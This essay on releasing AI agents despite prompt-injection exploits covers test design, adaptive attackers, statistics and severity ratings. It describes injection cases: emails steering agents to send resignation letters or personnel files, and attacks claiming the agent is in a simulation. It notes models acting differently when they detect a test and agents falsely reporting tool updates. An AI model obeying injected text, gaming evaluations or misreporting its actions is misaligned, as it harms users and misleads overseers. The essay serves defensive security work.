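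Attackers can write these exploits in plain language, without source code or programming skill, which should make them easier to rediscover than software vulnerabilities. But a developer's testers can have advantages that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that could read the target agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outside users. This attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. An exploit that required such access to find is weaker evidence of imminent abuse than one an outsider found with an ordinary account.

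Ablon and Bogart suggest that a low rediscovery rate may mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are so many that two people rarely find the same one. The second explanation seems more likely for prompt injection, since the competition's participants kept finding successful attacks at a steady rate.

The argument runs into difficulty if many other messages also work, because blocking the release to fix one wording then protects almost nobody. Attackers will use another message. Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer repairs the weakness behind the message, or if a control outside the model limits what any successful message can do. The second premise is more plausible when it refers to the weakness, but the developer then has to repair or contain that weakness, not just fix the wording.

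### Shared, hidden and without consent

The third premise usually holds for an agent that a developer hosts centrally, for the reasons in the previous section. It can also hold for flaws in the ordinary software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another browser extension could imitate a user's click and make the agent read that user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the same flaw as high severity by default and critical for users who had let the agent act without asking.

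Users may not notice an attack because they tend to read only the agent's final answer. Many products also show a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in the competition, its final answer met the criteria for hiding that action about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some users would therefore see a sign that something had gone wrong, but only after the file had left the company.

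A warning may not solve the problem of consent. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the programmer Willison (2025) says he doesn't think it's reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. Even if they could, their agreement wouldn't cover the colleague whose personnel file the assistant leaks. Consent is more plausible for volunteers who know about the exploit and use accounts that contain nobody else's data. The fourth premise is therefore a better reason to withhold an agent from the public than from informed testers.

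### What a month of waiting costs

Nobody knows precisely the two quantities that the fifth premise compares, but an example can illustrate the comparison. The previous section assumed, for illustration, a million users who each gain $5 a month and an exploit that could compromise 50,000 agents, with a loss of $10,000 each. If a repair takes one month, waiting costs $5 million in lost benefits. Releasing now risks a loss of $500 million if attackers find the exploit and use it fully before the repair.

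Waiting a month is better if the chance that an attacker finds and uses the exploit in that time is above 1%. The private exploits in the RAND data had a rediscovery rate of about 0.3% a month (a third of the 90-day figure), which would favour releasing. Chrome's rate of 6.9% would favour waiting, with an expected loss of $34.5 million. The decision therefore depends on which published rate is used. These rates also describe people who made their finds public, and attackers who would use the exploit may be more or less common.

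Severity matters as much. If each compromise cost $100, the largest possible loss would be $5 million, and waiting would break even only if attackers were certain to find the exploit. The case for withholding release is therefore much stronger for an attack that leaks personnel files than for one that marks a newsletter as read.

### No agent resists every attack

Participants in both competitions broke every model they attacked, so a rule that blocked release after any successful attack would have blocked all of those agents. This is a good objection to such a rule, but the five premises don't imply the rule. They give no reason to block an agent because of a successful attack that nobody can repeat or that has trivial effects.

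Willison accepts much of what the objection treats as absurd, at least for some designs. Shortly before Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome in August 2025, he predicted that the whole concept of a browser extension that acts for the user was "fatally flawed". Anthropic then reported that safeguards had reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent worked without asking for approval. Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and found it hard to imagine when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He credited Anthropic for its openness about the risks, including its advice against letting the agent work without approval, but still expected the approach to fail.

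Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, has a similar concern about browser agents. He says in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that testing can catch obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He thinks people have reason to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users until these agents have much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

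OpenAI agrees that developers are unlikely ever to solve prompt injection fully, but compares it to scams and social engineering, which society keeps under control without eliminating. It plans to find new attacks before criminals do, train the agent against them, and make successful attacks require more resources. In its later post on designing agents, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits refund amounts and flags suspicious messages.

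The comparison explains how an organisation can tolerate some successful deception, but it is less reassuring about agents with broad access. A refund limit caps the loss, but no similar cap exists when an agent can read a user's whole inbox and write to anyone. Copies of an agent also share their weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one worker may fail on the next.

The two sides disagree less about narrow agents than about broad ones. An attacker gains little from an assistant that can read one folder and send nothing, even with complete control of it. Willison's objection is most persuasive for agents that combine private data, text from strangers and the freedom to act, especially if removing any of these would make the product useless. Claude Opus 5 has since done much better in browser tests, but Willison's standard was completely reliable protection, which no finite test can establish.

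### The benefits of releasing sooner

Delay harms people who would have used the agent safely. Willison concedes that demand for browser automation is significant. A month's wait only postpones some of its benefits, but others are lost, such as help with an application due this week. A developer that considers only the harm from attacks will therefore wait too long.

Because delay is costly, the developer should hold back as little as possible. In the earlier example, suppose the ability to send email accounts for $1 of the assistant's $5 monthly value, and that removing it stops the leak. The developer could release everything else now, and a month without sending email would cost $1 million instead of $5 million. Holding back email would be worthwhile if the chance of a full attack were above 0.2%, which is lower than even the 0.3% monthly rate for private exploits. Removing email only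 works if the attacker has no other way to get the file out, such as making the agent open a web address that contains the stolen text.

### Attacks that appear only in real use

Testers can't anticipate everything that strangers will try. Nolan reports that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent. One might conclude that a developer should release early and learn from what happens.

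The chance to learn from real use is a good reason to start with a small release and watch it closely, but it doesn't justify releasing an agent with an exploit that testers have already found. The developer would learn how quickly criminals find the exploit, but users would be harmed in the process.

Developers can also learn some of this earlier by simulating attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker writes a malicious message, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the message several times before choosing a final version. In one case, it wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

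OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks from this system and released it to all Atlas users. It says it found these attacks before they appeared in real use. The update came about two months after the launch, so the objection is right that a developer can't finish looking for attacks before release. OpenAI's post gives no success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the update helped.

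### Rivals who release anyway

A developer may argue that waiting achieves nothing because its customers will use a competitor's agent instead. Suppose 80% of the million users would switch to an equally useful and vulnerable product. The delay would then prevent only 20% of the expected harm, but it would also forgo only 20% of the benefits, since the people who switched would still have an agent. Waiting therefore still becomes worthwhile at a 1% chance of attack. The developer would lose revenue to the competitor, but that loss doesn't justify exposing users to the exploit.

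The objection is more serious if the rival's agent is less secure. Models in the 2026 competition differed widely in security, so a careful developer's delay could push users towards a much more vulnerable product. To make this argument, the developer would need evidence about the rival's agent, and would have to include its own agent's known exploit in the comparison as well as the average success rate of attacks.

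Rivals can also cooperate on security. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition paper. The organisers gave each participating lab the attack data on its own models and on open-weight models, and shared the full dataset with the British and American government institutes. Nolan mentions that the browser maker Brave disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's competing browser, Comet. A developer that finds an exploit likely to work on rival systems can warn its competitors, so that they don't gain an advantage by not knowing about it. But these examples only involve finding and reporting flaws, and competitors may be much less willing to delay their products together.

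### The incentive to test less

If any successful attack blocks a release, a team that wants to meet its deadline has a reason to test less thoroughly. At the 0.5% success rate from the previous section's example, a team that makes 10 attempts has a 95% chance of passing, while a team that makes 1,000 will almost certainly be blocked, even though it has learned more about its agent.

Limiting the rule to serious and repeatable attacks helps, because testers can report minor findings without stopping the release. But a team that finds one serious attack that works may also be tempted not to rerun it, so that nobody can call it repeatable. A serious attack that succeeds should therefore hold up the release until someone has rerun it enough times to find out how reliable it is. The developer also has to set the amount of testing before anyone sees the results.

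Organisations can reward findings as well. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report in the company's products, and Herr and colleagues describe these programmes as increasingly popular. But a bounty may not change the behaviour of an internal team whose managers want the product released on time.

### The rule that survives

A known, repeatable attack with serious consequences should block release until the developer fixes or contains it. The objections refute only the broader rule that any successful attack should block release.

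Repair means fixing the weakness behind the attack. If the email assistant refuses the testers' original message but obeys a paraphrase, the developer hasn't repaired it. Containment means that the attack can still fool the model but can no longer do serious harm. OpenAI describes a control of this kind in ChatGPT. The control detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Blocking is stronger because a hurried user may approve a request without reading it.

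The rule does not require a precise estimate of how likely someone else is to find the attack. If the consequences are serious enough, even a small chance can justify waiting, and containing the attack is often much less disruptive than delaying the whole product. A developer could still argue for an exception if the exploit were extremely hard to find and the delay unusually harmful, but it would need evidence for both claims.

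Willison could fairly reply that the rule covers only attacks that somebody has found. An agent with no known exploit may still have many unknown ones, so satisfying the rule isn't enough to justify a release. The developer also needs a reason to think an undiscovered attack would do limited harm. For the email assistant, a mail server that blocks personnel files from leaving the company is a better reason than another hundred attack messages that happened to fail.

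## Setting the test and the pass mark in advance

A team that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that its agent meets. It might also drop a scenario as unrealistic because the agent failed it, or stop testing while no attack has yet succeeded. Writing down the test and the pass mark beforehand removes most of this freedom.

No outside standard defines how much testing is enough, so a developer has to design its own test and be able to defend its choices. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers decide how much to test project by project, and that only about 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security, privacy or speed.

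### The threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack the agent, what they control and what they want. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for prompt injection. Its threat model treats the user and the software that runs the agent as trusted, and everything the agent's tools bring back as untrusted. The attacker can write something the agent will read, such as an email or a hotel review, and can keep trying and see which attempts succeed. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for or which defence the agent has.

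This attacker may want the agent to use a tool the user never asked for, or to use the right tool with the wrong details. The second is easy to overlook. If a user asks the email assistant to reply to a supplier, an attack might change only the recipient.

The threat model should also state what the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the outputs. They recommend telling human testers about any defences, because a defence that works only while its design is secret may not work for long. Listing the attackers who are out of scope, such as someone who has stolen the user's password, also helps prevent readers from assuming that the result covers them.

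### Actions that must never occur

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the people responsible for a system must say what they cannot allow it to do, as well as what they want from it. For an agent, each forbidden action should be something a tester can find in the log. It is hard to check whether an agent leaked confidential information, but a program can check whether it sent an attachment to an address the user had not approved.

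A list of failures that covers only obvious thefts would be too short. In one email scenario that Dziemian and colleagues used, the injected text told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would miss the deadline. Harm can also come from a series of routine administrative steps. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, mention listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which together amount to a ransomware attack.

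An attack's chance of success also depends on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and sorted the requests by how much outside text determines what the agent does. A request to change an address to a stated one specifies everything. For a request to pay a bill, the agent has to take the amount and payee from the bill, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever wrote the list choose the actions. Against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on tasks of the to-do-list kind, and 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two. A test made up of precise requests would therefore make an agent look safer than it is for people who give it open-ended ones.

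### Freezing the configuration

A result holds only for the configuration the testers attacked, which includes the exact model version, its instructions, tools and permissions, any filters around it, and how much it reasons before acting.

Results for a defence don't carry over from one model to another. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected instructions, against the same kind of attacker on two models. With the filter in place, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that buys a filter because of its published results still has to test it with its own agent.

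Freezing is harder when another company hosts the model, since the provider may update it without changing its name. The developer should ask for a fixed version, or repeat part of the test just before release to check that the results still hold.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest adversarial test to run replays a fixed set of known attacks. It is useful for comparing versions, but a model or filter can do well on it by recognising those particular attacks.

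Nasr and colleagues tested how much this matters on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers attacked each defence with methods that repeatedly propose messages, score the system's responses and revise the most promising messages. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts for up to 800 queries, using written feedback and a score from a second model. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

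The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and the adaptive search raised this to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

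Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know this, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | Nasr and colleagues |
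| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The first row is perhaps the most useful for someone designing a test. Every fixed attack failed against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a developer who added a filter and then measured a 0% attack success rate would have learned nothing about the filter.

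Later work mostly supports this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found attack success rates of up to 50.0% on a small model for defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker only six rounds of revision and a count of successes, which may partly explain their lower figures.

Defences that restrict what the agent may do have resisted attacks better than those that try to recognise malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan every action before reading untrusted text, because the design of those defences would have blocked most of their attacks. Progent, for example, limits the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it cut the attacks' average success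 rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. That was a single handmade attack, so the evidence is limited. With Progent, the agent also completed 28.5% of its office tasks instead of 56.3%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller loss of usefulness for Progent, at most 7 percentage points. A pass mark needs to include a minimum level of usefulness, because an agent could otherwise pass by refusing to do anything.

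### Choosing the attackers

The most recent evidence that the attacker's skill matters comes from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They note that attacks collected in the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 copies of a language model, working in eight teams that shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each copy had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320.

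With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attackers succeeded in 34% of 100 scenarios. They had succeeded in 13% within the first 150 attempts, while weaker Gemini models given the same number of attempts succeeded in none or almost none. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers would have seen the target resist nearly every attack and could have overestimated its security.

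The researchers switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures don't measure the security of Google's products. The injected goals were also harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that refuses to steal a file may have recognised the theft without having learned to ignore strangers' instructions. The model they tested might therefore do better against openly malicious requests.

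An automated attacker can also fail because it is badly set up. *RAISED* (2026) describes a test of a defence that used an adaptive attacker, but the attacker never received useful feedback to improve its attacks. The paper rightly does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness. Testers can guard against this problem by first running the attacker on an agent they know is vulnerable. If it can't break that agent, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new one is robust.

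Human experts find weaknesses that automated attackers miss, but their advantage is smaller than the overall success rates suggest. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison on 29 scenarios, the human participants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%. But the search ran only once per scenario, while hundreds of people could attempt each one. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Hiring one expert is no substitute for running a competition, and automated attackers have improved since the study. A developer with a widely used agent should probably pay for both a competition and automated attacks, and keep the fixed set as a quick check for old weaknesses.

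### The attack budget

The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of time, each attacker gets. An attempt should mean one message sent to one run of the agent. Without such a definition, results are hard to compare. For instance, Ma and colleagues' six rounds involve more than six runs because they try each message on several user requests.

Testers should report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because a single success rate doesn't show how much persistence helps an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures of this kind for strong attacks on that model: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The repeated-attempts formula would have predicted over 99% after 100, so testers need to measure success rates over many attempts rather than calculate them from the rate for one.

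Even 100 attempts may be too few. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' search broke GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, the first success took a median of 110 queries, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed at least half of them. Their search usually gained little after 100 to 200 queries, but Kurakin and colleagues' attackers more than doubled their successes between 150 and 320 attempts. A sensible limit on attempts therefore depends on the attacker, and testers should be suspicious of one that ends the test while successes are still accumulating.

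Attackers should also be allowed to use what they learn in one scenario in the next, as real attackers would. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the attackers started with an empty list of successful strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the list had to stay empty, but in only 5% when the attackers could add to it as they went.

### How many clean trials are enough

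As in the repeated-attempts formula, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate after n clean trials is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

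| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 123 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of a million users had agents that read the attacker's text. After 123 clean trials, the attack's true success rate could still be high enough to compromise 24 of those users. Lowering that upper bound to one user takes about 3,000 clean trials.

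The rule fails when trials are not independent, and variants of one attack rarely are. If the assistant ignores an email that pretends to come from the compliance department, it will probably ignore most rewordings of that email as well. Statisticians correct for this with an approximate effective number of trials:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of variants of each idea and ρ, the correlation between them, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always succeed or fail together). As an illustration, take 3,000 trials made up of 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 59 independent trials, and the bound is about 5% instead of 0.1%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is 10%.

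Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every trial had the same result. The cautious choice is to count ideas and report the 10%. Testers would then learn more from a new idea than from another hundred rewordings of an old one.

Even a correct bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test, not new methods. In Gemini 4 Argon's results, the competition's attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, while the new attackers broke 34% of scenarios. The scenarios and goals differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but no number of extra trials with the old attacks would have predicted the 34%.

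### Scoring errors

Testers run too many trials to read them all, so a program or another language model usually decides whether each attack succeeded. A program that checks the agent's actions is more reliable where it can be used. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool, which a judge reading only the final answer could easily miss. He reports the median of ten runs for each configuration. A median is reasonable for a quality score, but it would hide a forbidden action that occurred in one run of ten, and even one occurrence is a finding.

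Programs make mistakes too, especially when they look for an exact match. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. In one of their examples, the agent records the injected blood pressure correctly but gets the heart rate wrong, so the attack counts as a failure. Under the same rule, the email assistant could send the personnel file to a slightly misspelt address and the program would record that the assistant had resisted the attack.

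Some questions, such as whether a summary hides what the agent did, need a judge that can interpret text. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to score such criteria from 0 to 10 and counted any score above 7 as success. They based the threshold on experience from earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data. An adaptive attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the agent. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so they checked successful attacks by hand.

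Missed successes are the more dangerous error, because nobody reviews a run that looks clean. If a scorer detects only 80% of forbidden actions, then 3,000 apparently clean trials give a bound of 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. The developer can measure the detection rate by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the scorer finds.

### Models that recognise a test

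A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Developers train models on simulated attacks, so a model could learn to be more cautious when it sees artificial details. Many of the AgentDojo attacks that Nasr and colleagues print contain instructions to write to the same invented person at the same address. A model that had seen this material in training might be more cautious with it than with a real email, and the test would then overstate the model's security.

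A test can also overstate how often an agent would fail in real use. The largest group of similar attacks in the Gray Swan competition worked by telling the model that it was inside a simulation. Some models are evidently more likely to fail when their input suggests that the situation isn't real.

Testers can check whether the agent behaves differently when it detects a test by running the same attacks in two versions of the mailbox, one obviously artificial and one with the clutter, odd formatting and long threads of real mail. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in the first and 4% in the second (illustrative figures), testers should use the 4%. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested may also help, although a model could react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

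### A pass mark for the email assistant

The numbers in this example are illustrative. With 60 tasks, if no attack succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of similar tasks that the same attackers could break. The example also requires 100 reruns of any attack that works once. An attack that fails all 100 could still work up to 3% of the time, which might be too often for a product with a million users, so a larger release would need more reruns.

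1. **Configuration.** The test covers one fixed version of the assistant, including its model, instructions, mail filter and reasoning setting. The assistant can read, search, send and delete mail and open web links. The result lapses if anyone changes any of this.
2. **Attacker.** The attacker is an outsider who can send the user any number of emails and attachments, knows how the defences work and can use the best publicly available language model. The attacker cannot log in to the user's account or alter the assistant's software.
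3. **Forbidden actions.** The assistant must never send a message to anyone the user has not approved, send content that the user did not ask it to send, open a web address that contains text from the mailbox, or obey an email that tells it to delete or hide a message the testers have labelled important. Testers record other failures separately, and the severity levels determine what happens to those.
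4. **Tasks.** Of the 60 tasks, 20 state everything the assistant should do, 20 leave some details to the emails, and 20 leave the choice of action to the emails. Half use mailboxes modelled closely on real ones, and testers report those results separately.
5. **Fixed attacks.** Testers try 50 known attacks, based on at least 25 different ideas, once on each task. This makes 3,000 trials.
6. **Adaptive attacks.** An automated attacker gets 300 attempts at each task and keeps what it learns. It must first break an undefended version of the assistant in at least half of the tasks, or the testers replace it. Ten human experts, at least five of them from outside the company, then get 40 hours each and a full description of the defences.
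7. **Scoring.** A program checks the log of every run, and a language model checks whether summaries omit important messages. Together they must first detect all of 100 planted violations. Two people read every run that either of them flags.
8. **Reruns.** Testers send any message that causes a forbidden action to 100 fresh copies of the assistant doing the same task. One further success makes it a repeatable exploit.
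9. **Result.** The assistant passes if the testers complete every step, find no repeatable exploit, and see it complete at least 90% of the tasks correctly when nobody is attacking it. Whether it passes or fails, they report the share of tasks broken after 1, 10, 100 and 300 automated attempts. Nobody may change the pass mark or the attack budget once the first trial has begun.

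## Deciding whether to block, restrict or release

Suppose the email assistant fails that test because a fake email from the compliance department makes it send a personnel file to a stranger. If the attack is repeatable, the developer can't release the assistant as it stands. The developer could hold back the whole product, remove the assistant's ability to send email, or start with a few users who know about the problem. The choice depends on how reliably the attack works and what an attacker could do with it.

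### Reproducing the failure

Huo and colleagues write that a failed run can result from a genuine defect, chance variation in the model's output, something in the environment, or a combination of these. To tell these causes apart, testers need the full log, including the model version, the user's request, the contents of the mailbox and every tool call. They then send the same message to fresh copies of the assistant doing the same task, 100 times in the example above. Microsoft's bounty programme for Copilot similarly required outsiders to report a flaw that was reproducible on the latest version.

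Testers should leave the original success out of the count. They chose this message because it worked, so including that run would make the message look more reliable than it is, especially if there are few reruns. If 50 of 100 reruns succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the reliability runs from about 40% to 60%, which is precise enough for most decisions. If only one succeeds, the true figure could be as high as about 5%, and it is safer to assume 5%.

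Even if the attack fails in all 100 reruns, its true success rate could still be 3%. In the worked example below, that rate could mean 90 compromises over three days, so testers should do more reruns when the attack would cause a very harmful action.

The next step is to vary the user's request. The message might work half the time when the user asks for a summary of the day's mail and never when the user asks for one supplier's phone number. The developer then needs both success rates and an estimate of how often users make each kind of request.

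### Five questions about the exploit

Once testers know how reliable the exploit is, the developer can estimate the harm by answering five questions:

1. How bad is the action, and can anyone undo it?
2. Who can deliver the attack?
3. Does it work unchanged on other users?
4. Would the user notice?
5. Does a control outside the model stop it?

The developer should grade an exploit by the worst action it could cause, because an attacker can often keep most of a message and change the request. Microsoft has a similar rule for Windows: if an attacker can combine a flaw with something the software does by design to cause a worse type of failure, the flaw gets the worse rating. An exploit that only makes the email assistant search for a personnel file could be more serious than it looks, because the assistant can also send email by design and might send the file to the attacker. Testers should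 check by rerunning the exploit with the more harmful request, since a model may follow a stranger's harmless instruction but refuse to steal a file.

Three levels of severity are enough for the email assistant. A failure is minor if someone can easily undo it, such as a newsletter moved to the wrong folder. It is serious if repairing the damage takes significant effort, such as restoring deleted mail from a backup. It is irreversible if nobody can repair it, such as the leak of a personnel file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a finer scale for coding agents, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is an example of a 10. Graders should consider the consequences as well as the action itself. If the assistant wrongly marks an email as read, the user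 can change it back in a second, but may already have missed a deadline in the email.

Anyone with an email account might be able to deliver the attack, or only colleagues who can edit a shared document. An attack that requires a supplier's hacked account will reach fewer users than one that any stranger can send. But the developer should be wary of assuming that this requirement makes the attack unlikely, because criminals do break into accounts.

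Testers can find out whether the exploit works unchanged by sending it to mailboxes with different owners, languages and settings. If only the recipient's name has to change, the message should still count as unchanged, since ordinary mailing software can fill in names.

Users can stop an attack if they notice it before the assistant acts. After that, they can only report it, which may still protect others by getting the flaw fixed sooner.

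The last question concerns a compensating control, a limit outside the model that reduces the harm when the model obeys an attacker. Testers should run the exploit again with the control switched on, then let attackers try to get around it. *What is SSVC?*, from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, says that a successful mitigation must reliably interrupt the attack, so defenders have to detect the attack reliably and early enough to respond.

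### What existing severity ratings leave out

Security teams already grade software flaws, and a developer can reuse much of their work. Three common grading methods are Microsoft's bug bar, the CVSS score and the SSVC decision tree.

A bug bar is a table that fixes in advance how severe each type of flaw is. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced that the company had extended its bug bar to AI. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating is Important if the attack needs at least one click from the user.

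The compliance email would therefore be Critical if the assistant read new mail automatically. If the assistant read mail only when the user asked for a summary, the rating might drop to Important, although the same file would leave the company and many users ask for a summary every morning. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table doesn't include the attack's measured reliability or the number of users. A bug bar is a good way to set the severity level because it is quick to apply and hard to dispute afterward, but it doesn't establish whether 5,000 users would be an acceptable first release.

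The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security organisation FIRST manages, scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the basic measurements in version 4. The scorer records the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, any special conditions or privileges it requires, and whether a user must take part. The scorer then rates the effects on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems as high, low or none.

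CVSS v4.0 makes finer distinctions about users than the bug bar does. According to Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0*, user interaction is "active" if an educated user could spot the attack and "passive" if the user could not reasonably do so, and passive interaction makes the score more severe. Asking an assistant to summarise the morning's email is probably passive, since the user has no way of knowing that one of the messages contains an attack.

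FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk. Scorers can add information about current threats and the organisation using the software. Where they don't, FIRST assumes the most severe values. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that only the organisations using the software can supply this context. A base score would therefore be the same for a pilot with 5,000 users and a release to 2 million. It also has no input for a reliability of 50%, and the supplemental measurements in version 4 don't change the score.

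Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is closer to a release decision. Cert-IST's *SSVC* (2021) describes CVSS as a metric and SSVC as a process that produces a decision. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A software supplier considers whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to attackers, how much control it gives them, and how it affects public safety. A decision tree then turns the answers into one of four priorities:

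- **Defer:** take no action for now.
- **Scheduled:** repair it during normal work.
- **Out-of-cycle:** repair it sooner than usual, perhaps with extra resources.
- **Immediate:** use every available resource, and pause normal operations if necessary.

A flaw is more useful to attackers if they can automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them, and if each target is valuable. An attacker could probably automate the compliance email, and the human resources department's mailbox would be a more valuable target than most, so CERT/CC would rate an attack on it "super effective", the highest category of usefulness. Under SSVC, a sufficiently low chance of total control counts as only partial control, which makes some allowance for unreliable exploits.

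SSVC is a poor fit for an unreleased agent in other ways. Nobody can have attacked the product in real use, so the part of the tree that covers past attacks can't show how attractive it will be to criminals. The safety scale comes from an industrial standard and has a high threshold for financial harm, counting even losses that several people can't readily absorb as "negligible". The supplier's version of the tree has no step for the number of users, although CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* says that the system accounts for how widespread a product is. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* says that the supplier's tree covers only the priority of building a patch. A developer could therefore give the exploit top priority for repair and still not know whether to release the assistant in the meantime.

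### Four outcomes

The five answers lead to one of four decisions.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| An outsider can cause an irreversible action, no control reliably stops it, and the product is useless without the capability involved | Block the release |
| The same, but the product is still useful without that capability | Release without the dangerous capability |
| Someone can repair the harm, but there might be more cases than the developer can handle | Release to a limited group |
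| The expected harm is small, or a tested control stops the attack | Release with a residual risk that a named person accepts until a set date |

For an irreversible action, a limited release is reasonable only with the kind of informed volunteers described earlier. Otherwise, limiting the release only reduces the number of people harmed.

If testers can't answer one of the questions, the developer should assume the worst plausible answer. FIRST does this for missing context, and Bousetouane blocks a release if required evidence is missing. Otherwise, a developer might get a more favourable decision by investigating less.

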